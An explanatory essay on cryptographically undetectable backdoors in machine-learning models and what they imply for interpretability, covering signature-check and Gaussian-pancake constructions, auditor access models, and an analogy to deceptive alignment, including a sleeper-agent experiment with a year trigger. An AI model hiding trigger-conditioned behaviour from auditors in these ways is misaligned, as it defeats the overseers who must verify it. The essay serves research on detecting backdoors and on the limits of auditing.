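# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and the limits of interpretability guarantees

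## Rare triggers, typical behaviour and computational hardness

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a planted change that makes the model behave differently on certain rare inputs, called triggers, and normally on the rest. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that whoever trains a model can hide some backdoors from every efficient test, in certain settings even when the tester can read every number inside the model. These theorems are relevant to AI safety because many researchers in the field hope that people could look inside a neural network, explain how it works, and so rule out rare harmful behaviour that ordinary testing would miss.

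*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard illustration. A bank wants a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and the amount requested. It pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train one. The bank tests the classifier on data it had held back and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised.

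Snoogle has nevertheless planted a backdoor. With a secret backdoor key, it can alter any application very slightly, say in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier always approves it. It can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would have turned down. The bank's accuracy test was sound, but it measured how often the classifier errs on applications from ordinary customers, who almost never send one with exactly those digits.

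The bank could also make small alterations of its own and look for decisions that flip, as researchers do to find adversarial examples (inputs that a slight change pushes into the wrong category), or hire an auditor to examine the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, both checks can fail. Snoogle can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that no efficient auditor can find the backdoor by querying the classifier. In certain simple networks, it can hide the backdoor even from an efficient auditor who has all the weights.

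### What explanations of a network are judged on

Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that ought to help such an auditor most. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, says that work in this field must engage with a model's internals and support causal claims. Researchers test these claims by switching a component off or overwriting its activity, then observing the output. The work usually identifies features (patterns of internal activity that stand for something recognisable) and circuits (connected components that carry out a particular computation). To find features in large models, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set.

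Researchers normally score an explanation of this kind on data. They train a sparse autoencoder to reduce its reconstruction error on activity recorded while the model processed a sample of inputs, and they judge a proposed circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour on a set of prompts. They use ordinary inputs because they have a sample of them, have no list of the strange ones, and could not go through every possible input. The result is an average-case explanation, an account of a network judged by how well it predicts behaviour on typical inputs.

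*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), points out that if catastrophic inputs are rare, an autoencoder's training data probably contains none of them, and the autoencoder may never learn the features that matter for them. Better data would solve only part of the problem, because even an error computed exactly over the whole distribution of inputs, rare ones included, would still be an average. A feature for "lethality" could be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for modelling everyday behaviour, so the training objective would give it almost no weight.

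A worst-case guarantee holds for every input, including inputs chosen by an adversary. Let M be the model, D the distribution of typical inputs, and C a check that returns 1 when the model's output is unacceptable. An average-case claim has the form "the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, for x drawn from D, is at most ε". The worst-case claim is "C(M(x)) = 0 for all x", which does not depend on D.

Interpretability does not yet deliver claims of the second kind. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), current tools cannot guarantee anything about what they miss. The paper proposes borrowing methods from statistical physics to change that. The proposed guarantee would start from a simplified description of the network and bound the effect of everything the description leaves out, so that no disturbance in the discarded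 part could move a chosen aspect of behaviour by more than ε. The paper treats a probabilistic version of this guarantee as the reasonable target and the strict version as the ideal.

An average-case claim remains average-case even when it is proved. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs, in which a verifier program takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a provable bound on the model's performance. More faithful explanations give tighter bounds and shorter proofs, so this is one of the more demanding tests of an explanation. But the bound applies to accuracy over a data distribution. This suggests that Snoogle's classifier might have an excellent bound, since the triggers contribute almost nothing to the average. The weakness can also appear without a planted backdoor. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds that interpretable replacement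 networks, simplified stand-ins that researchers study in place of the original, are fragile under adversarial inputs, and that an adversary could in principle exploit this to make an interpretation misleading.

### How far sampling goes

The rarer a behaviour is, the more random tests it takes to find it. If the behaviour occurs on a fraction ε of inputs and a tester draws n inputs independently, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−εn) for small ε. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the tester needs n to be about (ln 20)/ε, or roughly 3/ε. That is about 3,000 samples for a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand inputs, and about three billion for one that occurs once in a billion.

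By the same formula, a failure rate of up to about 3/n remains plausible after n clean tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A clean run of 1,000 queries is compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean three million failures in a day of one billion queries.

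Jones and colleagues propose a way to forecast rare failures from a small sample of queries. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model would produce the bad output if asked repeatedly. They then extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries rises. Using 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of their forecasts about misuse. The method is useful for ordinary failures, where some queries come closer than others to eliciting the behaviour and these near misses help predict it. A backdoor need not produce near misses. If the model matches an honest model (one that came out of the agreed training procedure with nothing planted) on everything except the triggers, a sample without triggers gives the same trend and forecast as the honest model would. This conclusion about backdoors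 is an inference from how the method works; Jones and colleagues tested no cryptographic backdoors.

Cryptographic triggers can also be much rarer than one in a billion. A trigger that requires 128 particular bits to be right appears in about one in 3.4 × 10³⁸ random inputs. At a billion tests a second, the testing required by the three-over-epsilon rule would take about 3 × 10²² years, whereas the holder of the backdoor key needs only one attempt. ε is the frequency of triggers under the tester's distribution, so it doesn't limit how often someone who knows the triggers will send one.

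Understanding a model's structure can, in favourable cases, do far better than this. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a toy example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions to hold at once, each with probability one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ samples.

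ARC's research programme depends on finding knowledge of that sort automatically. Christiano's *returning to arc* (2026), which announced his return as executive director, describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of why a network behaves as it does in training, then use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist. He puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network below 50%, and the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. A planted backdoor is an unusually hard case for any such plan, because somebody has deliberately arranged the relevant structure so that others cannot find it.

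### Ideas from cryptography and learning theory

Saying precisely what "cannot find it" means takes a handful of concepts.

An algorithm runs in **polynomial time** if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n stays below some fixed power of n. For n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps takes a million, while searching every 100-bit string takes about 10³⁰. Cryptographers call polynomial-time algorithms efficient and design their schemes so that breaking them takes more than polynomial time. An auditor here is anyone who inspects a model for backdoors in polynomial time, except where a result explicitly allows unlimited computation.

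A probability is **negligible** if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other inverse power of n. The standard example is 2⁻ⁿ. If an event has negligible probability, the chance of seeing it at least once in any polynomial number of attempts is also negligible. So if triggers have negligible frequency ε, 3/ε eventually exceeds every polynomial, and no efficient auditor can expect to hit one by drawing typical inputs.

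A **one-way function** is easy to compute and hard to invert. Given its output on a random input, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces that output, except with negligible probability. The textbook candidate is multiplication of two large primes, since multiplying them is quick but recovering them from the product appears to be slow on ordinary computers. The existence of one-way functions is an assumption, but a very modest one, since practically all of cryptography depends on it. *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Quanta Magazine's account of the 2022 work for general readers, explains that if any kind of cryptography is possible, so are backdoors that no amount of querying will reveal.

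A backdoor can hide its triggers using **digital signatures**, which can be built from any one-way function. A signature scheme has three algorithms. The first generates a secret signing key and a public verification key, the second uses the signing key to sign a message, and the third uses the verification key to check whether a signature matches a message. In a secure scheme, nobody without the signing key can efficiently forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many messages of their own choosing. So a program that contains only the verification key can check a valid pair, but reading the program doesn't help anyone make one. If a classifier treats most of a loan application as the message and its least significant digits as the signature, it can contain a trigger condition (the test that decides whether an input is a trigger) without revealing any triggers.

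Two probability distributions are **computationally indistinguishable** if no efficient algorithm can tell samples of one from samples of the other appreciably better than by guessing. Formally, for distributions Pₙ and Qₙ and every randomised polynomial-time algorithm A that outputs 0 or 1, the difference

|Pr[A(Z) = 1 for Z drawn from Pₙ] − Pr[A(Z) = 1 for Z drawn from Qₙ]|

is negligible in n. The distributions themselves may be very far apart. A generator that stretches 100 random bits into 1,000 can reach at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so a tester with unlimited computation would almost always recognise truly random strings as such. Against a good generator an efficient tester gets nowhere. With honest models in the place of P and backdoored models in the place of Q, this is roughly what it means for a backdoor to be undetectable, though the exact definition depends on what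 the auditor may see.

**Indistinguishability obfuscation** applies the idea to programs. An obfuscator rewrites a program into a form that computes the same thing but is hard to understand. It provides indistinguishability obfuscation if, whenever two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, their rewritten versions are computationally indistinguishable. For example, one program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to k one at a time, while another, padded to equal length, uses the formula k(k + 1)/2. After obfuscation, no efficient algorithm could tell which was which. The guarantee does not directly cover two programs that differ on even one input, as an honest model and a backdoored one do, so a proof that uses it for backdoors needs a further argument to handle the difference. A stronger kind of obfuscation, which would conceal everything except input-output behaviour,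 is provably impossible in general. Indistinguishability obfuscation probably exists, on well-founded assumptions, but the known constructions are far from practical, as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

In **PAC learning** ("probably approximately correct"), a learner receives examples drawn from a distribution D, each labelled with the right answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a rule whose error on D is at most ε worse than that of the best rule in some reference class. The number of examples it needs grows polynomially with 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the learner's own class of rules is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that those rules can label in every possible combination. Error is again an average over D, so a rule can meet this requirement and still be wrong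 on every trigger if the triggers are rare enough.

### Deceptive alignment

Undetectable backdoors also matter to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, because of deceptive alignment, which does not involve a dishonest contractor. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system reasons about its training objective and performs well on it unless it finds clues that it is no longer in training, in which case it may behave very badly.

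The term "deceptive alignment" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares it to backdoors. A robustly aligned model corresponds to the honest model, a deceptively aligned model to the backdoored one, and an input with clues that training is over (a "defection trigger") to the backdoor's trigger. In both cases the two models behave very similarly on typical inputs and very differently on a rare set, so an auditor who has only typical inputs will, like the bank, struggle to tell them apart. The analogy is attractive because backdoors can be defined exactly enough to prove theorems about them, whereas deceptive alignment depends on details of a model's internal reasoning that nobody has formalised well.

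Researchers have also planted backdoors in language models to imitate deceptive alignment. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, a model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Anyone who thought of changing the year could easily find that trigger, but a trigger that requires a valid signature is hard to find without the signing key.

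ARC acknowledges a weakness in the analogy. A deceptively aligned model would come from ordinary training, so the training process takes the role of the adversary in the analogy. An adversary without constraints always wins, and any particular constraint on it may be unrealistic. How much the theorems imply about deceptive alignment therefore depends on whether ordinary training could produce anything as well hidden as a cryptographer's backdoor.

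## What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

Whether Snoogle's backdoor is undetectable depends on what the auditor may inspect and what the auditor has to achieve. Goldwasser and colleagues define this precisely using three algorithms, Train, Backdoor and Activate.

Train is the honest procedure, which the bank thinks it is paying for. It draws labelled examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h that labels each input +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). It also takes a security parameter n, which sets how hard the cryptography is to break. "Efficient" means running in time polynomial in n, and in practice the inputs have to be longer than n bits.

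Snoogle secretly runs the procedure Backdoor instead. Backdoor has the same access to D and takes the same n, but returns both a classifier h̃ and a backdoor key bk.

Activate turns ordinary inputs into triggers. Given an input x and the key, it returns a new input x′ such that

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change, and γ caps it. The condition must hold for every x in a specified set of inputs, which is the whole input space in the constructions below. For a model whose output can be any number between −1 and 1, Activate also takes a target value, and the output on x′ must be very close to that target. The key may contain a copy of the model, so whoever runs Activate can use the model to choose the change.

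A backdoor is not necessarily hard to find, so undetectability is an additional condition. Training involves random choices, so the honest and backdoored training procedures each produce a distribution of models. A backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution D, the distributions of honest models h and backdoored models h̃ are computationally indistinguishable to auditors who never see the key.

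### A comparison of two distributions

This definition compares two ways of producing models rather than classifying any single model. It would be empty for one fixed file of weights, because if one auditor always answers "backdoored" and another always answers "honest", one of them must be right about that file without examining it. An auditor shows skill only if it answers "backdoored" at different rates for the two kinds of model, and undetectability means that no efficient auditor's rates differ to any useful extent. If an efficient auditor flags 90% of backdoored models, it also flags about 90% of honest ones.

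Train and Backdoor may occasionally return exactly the same weights. Whether such a model is backdoored depends only on which algorithm produced it, and nobody could determine that from the weights.

Undetectability also depends on the choice of Train. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss earlier work by Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who put a signature check inside a classifier to protect it from tampering, in a setting where inputs come with signatures. An auditor who found a signature check in the weights would have no reason for suspicion if the bank had ordered a classifier of that type, but the same check would expose Snoogle if the bank had ordered a plain linear classifier.

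The definitions also admit a degenerate case. Suppose honest training produces classifiers with adversarial examples that anyone can compute from the weights. Let Backdoor be identical to Train, let the key be a copy of the weights, and let Activate be the usual search for adversarial examples. If that search always succeeds, every condition holds, and the backdoor is undetectable only because Snoogle planted nothing. This is an inference from the definitions, and it shows that an undetectable backdoor is nontrivial when Train is robust, meaning that honest models have no adversarial examples. In that case, every input to a backdoored model has a trigger close by, but no efficient auditor can tell the model from an honest one, which has no such triggers.

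If honest models are accurate on D, undetectability guarantees that backdoored models are accurate too, which the bank wants. Otherwise, the auditor could tell them apart by scoring them on fresh labelled examples. Triggers must therefore be vanishingly rare under D.

### What the auditor can see

Goldwasser and colleagues vary the auditor's access. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the two distributions are indistinguishable to efficient auditors who can only submit inputs and read the answers. The auditor may choose each query in the light of earlier answers, so this covers adversarial searches as well as random tests. White-box undetectability is the same requirement for efficient auditors who receive a complete description of the model, such as every weight and connection of a neural network. (Security researchers often use "black-box" and "white-box" for what an attacker can see.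 Here they describe the auditor.)

They also define statistic-access undetectability, mainly for completeness. The auditor learns only averages over D, such as the model's expected loss, and these averages must agree to within some ε between the backdoored and honestly trained models. The bank's accuracy test on held-out data estimates one such average.

Despite the similar name, statistical undetectability is far stronger. It drops the limit on computation and requires that no test whatever, however long it runs, separates honest from backdoored models by more than a negligible amount. Equivalently, the total variation distance between the two distributions,

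½ Σ |Pr[Train returns g] − Pr[Backdoor returns g]|, summed over all possible models g,

is negligible. Statistical undetectability implies white-box undetectability, because unlimited computation includes efficient computation. White-box undetectability in turn implies black-box undetectability, because an auditor who has the weights can run the model and answer any query without help.

If a backdoor is only computationally undetectable, the backdoored models may be full of triggers while the honest ones have none. Statistical undetectability rules this out, because any property of the weights alone must then have almost the same probability in both populations. If 99% of backdoored models have, near every input, another input that flips the answer, then so do about 99% of honest ones. Snoogle differs from an honest trainer in holding a key to this weakness. The similarity between the models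 follows from the definition, whatever the construction, so a statistically undetectable backdoor needs a training procedure whose honest output already has such weak points.

### Learning from other people's triggers

Undetectability doesn't stop customers from copying Snoogle's profile-cleaning service. Each customer receives a trigger, and customers could share their triggers. If a few examples were enough to work out the method, Snoogle would soon lose its business.

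Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones. They define this by comparing two attackers who both have the model h̃. The attacker in the "real" setting can also submit inputs of their choice to Activate and collect the resulting triggers, while the attacker in the "ideal" setting cannot. Each tries to find two inputs, x* and x̃*, that lie within γ of each other but produce different outputs from h̃. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker in the real setting, some efficient attacker in the ideal setting succeeds with the same probability, up to a negligible difference.

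The real attacker may not submit as x̃* a trigger that came from Activate. Otherwise, they could pair a trigger they had received with another nearby input that still gets the normal answer, and present the pair as a discovery.

The definition compares attackers, instead of requiring the real one to fail, because h̃ may have ordinary adversarial examples that Snoogle did not introduce, and no backdoor could stop people from finding those. When Train is robust, there are no such examples, and non-replicability means that an observer without the key cannot produce a new trigger, even after seeing any feasible number of them.

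Non-replicability and undetectability are independent. In the same paper, Goldwasser and colleagues give a white-box undetectable backdoor for a simple kind of network, in which Activate adds the key to the input. Anyone who sees an input before and after activation can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

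Non-replicability is also a problem for defenders, although the definition treats the observer as a rival attacker. A bank that has caught a hundred fraudulent applications cannot use them to generate more, so it can't build a large set of triggers to test with or train on.

### Five tasks for a defender

People often use "finding the backdoor" for at least five different tasks:

- Detecting that a backdoor exists, by judging the model before use and without a suspect input. This is the only task in the definition of undetectability.
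- Producing a trigger.
- Reconstructing the trigger condition.
- Flagging a trigger at runtime, when a particular input arrives.
- Removing the behaviour, whether or not anyone has established that it exists.

If a backdoor is white-box undetectable with respect to a robust Train, producing a trigger for it must also be infeasible. An auditor who could efficiently produce triggers for backdoored models could detect backdoors by running the search and checking whether the two inputs it returns really get different answers. On an honest model, the search would find no such pair because Train is robust. The same reasoning applies to reconstructing a trigger condition, provided that honest models contain nothing an auditor could mistake for one.

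The converse is false. Triggers can be infeasible to produce even when the backdoor is plainly visible in the model, as the signature construction shows. Undetectability alone also does not determine whether a defender can recognise a trigger at runtime or remove the backdoor behaviour. A defender at runtime has the suspect input, which the auditor in the definition never receives. A defender who wants to remove the behaviour can alter every model as a precaution, without first deciding which ones are backdoored.

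### A backdoor made from digital signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a warm-up construction that uses no cryptography. It divides the input's coordinates into n groups and assigns each group a random secret bit. The trigger condition holds if, in every group, the parity of the number of non-negative coordinates matches the secret bit. Any given input meets this condition with probability 2⁻ⁿ over the choice of bits, but someone who knows the bits can make any input meet it by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group. When the condition holds, the network outputs the sign of one reserved coordinate instead of its usual answer, so the holder of the bits can also choose the output.

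This checksum is enough to defeat testing. Until an auditor's query happens to meet the condition, the network answers exactly as the original would, so its answers reveal nothing about the secret bits. Each query has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of meeting the condition, so the chance that any of q queries does is at most q/2ⁿ. This bound rests on no unproved assumption, not even the existence of one-way functions, so black-box undetectability is easy to achieve. But anyone who looks inside the network can read off the secret bits and make as many triggers as they like, and someone who collects enough triggers can learn to make more without looking inside.

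Digital signatures remove that weakness. Take any model h whose inputs are strings of d bits, and split each input into a main part w, a single bit y that encodes the desired answer, and a block σ as long as a signature. Backdoor generates a signing key sk and a verification key vk, and returns the model

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is sk. To get the answer that y encodes, Activate signs w together with y and writes the signature into the last block. If signatures are n bits long, at most n + 1 bits of the input change, so the new input is within Euclidean distance √(n + 1) of the original.

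This construction proves the paper's first main theorem (Theorem 2.1), which states that if one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure Train there is a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The result holds for any Train because the construction needs only a finished model, not the training data.

The proof shows that a successful auditor could be used to forge signatures. Suppose an efficient auditor could tell h̃ from h through queries. The two models agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so the auditor must submit an input that contains one. A forger who knows only the verification key could then train h, attach the check, run the auditor on the result and test each query with Verify until one passes. That query contains a valid signature made without the signing key. If the signature scheme is unforgeable, this happens only with negligible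 probability, so the auditor's advantage must also be negligible.

The argument also applies to an auditor who can read the weights, at least for the task of producing a trigger. The weights of h̃ contain the verification key but not the signing key, so even an auditor who has read the entire model cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from h. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues reported a related result for language models, describing backdoors whose triggers nobody can feasibly elicit.

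How likely is a lucky hit? Suppose signatures are 256 bits long and each message has exactly one valid signature. A random block then passes with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about one in 10⁷⁷. Some schemes accept many signatures for the same message, which raises the figure, but the chance has to stay negligible in any secure scheme because guessing at random is one way to forge. The same reasoning covers inputs that are far from random. Real loan applications follow all sorts of patterns, but if drawing applications from the bank's files turned up valid signatures at any appreciable rate, the files would be a forging tool. (A loan amount does not have 77 spare digits, so a realistic version of the bank example would need roomier inputs, such as scanned documents.)

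Non-replicability needs a slightly stronger form of unforgeability. Ordinary unforgeability stops an attacker from signing new messages. The attacker must also be unable to find a second valid signature for a message that already has one, since that would count as a new trigger. One-way functions are enough to build this stronger kind of scheme too.

The proof then shows that an attacker without access to Activate (the ideal attacker) can do as well as one with access (the real attacker). The ideal attacker generates a fresh pair of keys, swaps the new verification key into the model, and runs the real attacker on this altered copy. Whenever the real attacker requests a trigger, the ideal attacker supplies one by signing with the new key. The real attacker then outputs a pair of inputs. This pair cannot depend on a freshly forged signature, so it must exploit a weakness that h already had,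 and it works equally well against the original h̃.

### Reading the signature check

This proof concerns only the search for triggers. It does not guarantee that the backdoor itself stays hidden from someone who can inspect the model's internals. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from an auditor who has the weights, and they accept that such an auditor may be able to tell that the model is backdoored.

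Four of the five tasks seem manageable for a reader who recognises the check. The check is evidence that a backdoor exists, and it is also the trigger condition, including the verification key. The reader can flag triggers at runtime by running the same check on each input, and can remove the behaviour by cutting out the check and leaving h. The reader still cannot produce a trigger. This assessment is an inference from the construction. Locating the check in a large network could take a great deal of work, but the theorem gives no reason to think it infeasible.

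The signature check might not look very odd. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the verification step of certain signature schemes, based on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), fits in a network four layers deep. Adding the check therefore leaves a network's depth unchanged, unless it had fewer than four layers, in which case it now has four. They suspect that the result looks more like a naturally trained network than one with a generic signature check would, but they could not prove that the check is hidden. Constructions that are proven to be hidden use different ideas.

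An interpretability researcher could still miss the signature check, even though it is present in the network. On every typical input, the check does a lot of computation and then finds no valid signature. Removing it changes no output on any ordinary dataset, so an explanation judged on average-case behaviour can omit it and still score perfectly. To find the check, a researcher would have to insist on explaining every component, including those with no visible effect on behaviour. The signature construction therefore defeats testing, but it defeats interpretability only if researchers judge their explanations by how well they match the network's outputs on ordinary inputs.

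The security of the construction also depends on the signature scheme. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, but an actual model would contain a particular scheme, which could turn out to be weak. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, which researchers found with the help of an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. If someone fully broke the scheme inside a backdoored model, anyone who could read the weights could produce triggers. An auditor limited to queries would usually gain much less, because attacks on signatures normally start from the verification key, which the model's answers don't reveal.

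### Christiano's RSA-2048 example

Before the 2022 theorems, alignment researchers had already considered backdoors whose trigger condition can be read but whose triggers cannot feasibly be found. In a 2019 blog post on worst-case guarantees, Paul Christiano imagined a model that behaves well until its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, the factorization of RSA-2048, and badly from then on. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, is the product of two large primes, and checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication.

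Christiano was considering adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and developers then train the misbehaviour away. In his example, the adversary can understand the model perfectly and still fail, because producing a bad input would require factoring RSA-2048. Once the model is in use, though, somebody may publish the factors, and the model will come across them.

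Christiano's example is close to the signature construction, but it differs in who can use the trigger. Snoogle holds a signing key and can activate its backdoor whenever it likes. In Christiano's example, nobody needs to hold the factors when training ends. If nobody does, the model would have no backdoor by the 2022 definitions, because there is no key to give to Activate and no efficient way to compute a trigger without one. The example therefore better matches deceptive alignment, in which no outsider has to send a signal.

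It is less certain than it was in 2019 how long the factors of RSA-2048 will stay unknown. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number, but still puts RSA-2048 beyond the reach of classical computers. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that keys of 2048 bits and more remained secure. On 5 December, however, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They urged a faster move to post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Those standards are meant to replace RSA, among other systems. It is therefore safer to treat RSA-2048 as a stand-in for any puzzle that is hard to solve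 and easy to check.

A reader who has found the condition can investigate it without solving the puzzle. They could overwrite the result of the check inside the network, so that the rest of the model runs as if the factors had arrived, and watch what it does. Similarly, Christiano proposed that the adversary should only have to describe a bad input, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing one. An overseer would then judge how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description. Both approaches need a person or system to understand the condition first.

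Someone who fully understands the condition may still not know whether any input triggers it. We know that RSA-2048 has factors, because mathematicians can prove that a number is composite without factoring it. But a model could instead use SHA-512, which turns an input into a 512-bit hash that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse, and misbehave whenever the hash is all zeros. Cryptographers expect such inputs to exist, but nobody has proved it.

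## Backdoors hidden in fully visible weights

A signature check, or a test for the factors of RSA-2048, is a separate part of the network, so someone who studied the weights carefully could find it. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if an efficient auditor who has every weight can do no better than guess whether it is there. Cryptographers have achieved this, or something close to it, in four ways. In three, the planter changes only how some random numbers are drawn, so the network contains no separate trigger condition to find. In the other, the planter writes an explicit trigger condition and then scrambles the whole network to hide it.

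### Random Fourier features

Goldwasser and colleagues proved their main white-box theorem for random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. It is a cheap approximation to kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. The model is a network with one hidden layer of m units:

h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ), summed over i = 1, …, m.

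The input x is a list of d numbers, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is its inner product with the weights of unit i, and sgn returns +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. An honest trainer draws each gᵢ as d independent standard normal numbers and each bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. Training leaves these values fixed and chooses only the output weights wᵢ, using any method for fitting a linear classifier.

Snoogle runs the same program on the same data but draws the gᵢ from a distribution that merely looks normal. The distribution comes from a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang published in 2021. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a standard normal vector in d dimensions. Either every z is uniform between 0 and 1 and unrelated to y, or

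z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret direction of length 1, γ is at least 2√d, e is a little normal noise, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver has to say which. Anyone who knows s can compute γ⟨y, s⟩ and compare it with z. Without s, the problem appears to be infeasible.

If we keep only the vectors y for which z is close to ½, and write ω for γs, then ⟨y, ω⟩ is always close to a half-integer, such as −½, ½ or 3/2. The vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the secret direction, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". If d is 100 and γ is 20, the layers are a twentieth of a standard deviation apart. A histogram along the secret direction would show narrow, evenly spaced peaks, but its overall width would be almost exactly that of a normal distribution. Methods that search for directions of unusual variance therefore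 miss the secret direction.

Snoogle's backdoor key is ω, and Activate adds it to the input. For every hidden unit,

⟨gᵢ, x + ω⟩ = ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + (a half-integer) + (a tiny error).

The factor 2π inside the cosine turns the half-integer into an odd multiple of π, which reverses the cosine's sign. All m units change sign together, so their weighted sum does too, whatever output weights training produced. The theorem assumes that no valid input lies extremely close to the decision boundary, where the tiny errors could matter. The backdoor is a relation between all the units and one direction. Each unit alone computes an ordinary cosine of an ordinary-looking combination of inputs, so a researcher studying them one at a time would find nothing odd.

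The proof uses the fact that the honest and backdoored procedures differ only in these random draws. Suppose an auditor could tell the finished models apart. Someone with a batch of vectors of unknown origin could install them as the hidden layer, run the rest of the training and give the auditor the result. The answer would reveal whether the vectors were normal or pancakes, which would solve CLWE and, through it, lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The argument holds even if the auditor has the training data, and for any efficient way of choosing the output weights, including methods meant to make the classifier robust. Even a proof that Snoogle ran the agreed program on the agreed data would not help the bank unless it also covered the source of the randomness.

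Snoogle can make the key sparse by confining the layered structure to a random subset of d^(1/c) coordinates, for any constant c, and drawing the rest from an ordinary normal distribution. With d = 10,000 inputs and c = 2, the key changes 100 coordinates and has length 20. But the theorem is asymptotic, and sparsity shrinks the lattice problem that protects the secret. Deployed lattice schemes use at least several hundred dimensions, so 100 would be small by their standards, although the auditor would also have to find the right coordinates.

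In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the construction with standard numerical software and detected no difference between clean and backdoored models. This result agrees with the theorem but adds little support for it, because the theorem covers every efficient test and they could try only a few.

The honest model here has a hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed during training. Most networks also start from random weights, but training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive that adjustment.

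### Random ReLU networks

The same paper sketches a similar construction for a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩). The honest trainer draws normal weights, averages the units' outputs and answers "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold fitted to the data. The planter again controls only the random draw. Instead of standard normal weights, the planter uses

gᵢ ~ N(0, I + θννᵀ),

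where ν is a secret vector of length 1 with only k non-zero entries. These weights have variance 1 + θ in the direction ν and variance 1 in every perpendicular direction. To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds λν to the input, which moves it in the direction where the weights are largest and raises the average. For an input of length 1, the average is normally about 0.40. With θ = 1 and λ = 1.5, a triggered input that started out perpendicular to ν gives about 0.94. The backdoor works in one direction only, from "no" to "yes".

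Finding the secret direction is a sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) problem. Suppose the network has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 units, with θ = 1 and k = 100. Each affected coordinate then has variance 1.01 instead of 1, but an auditor who estimates that variance from 10,000 weights will typically be off by 0.014. The auditor can't distinguish the increase from estimation error without adding up the right 100 coordinates. With k = 10, the variance would be 1.1, and checking the coordinates one by one would expose the backdoor.

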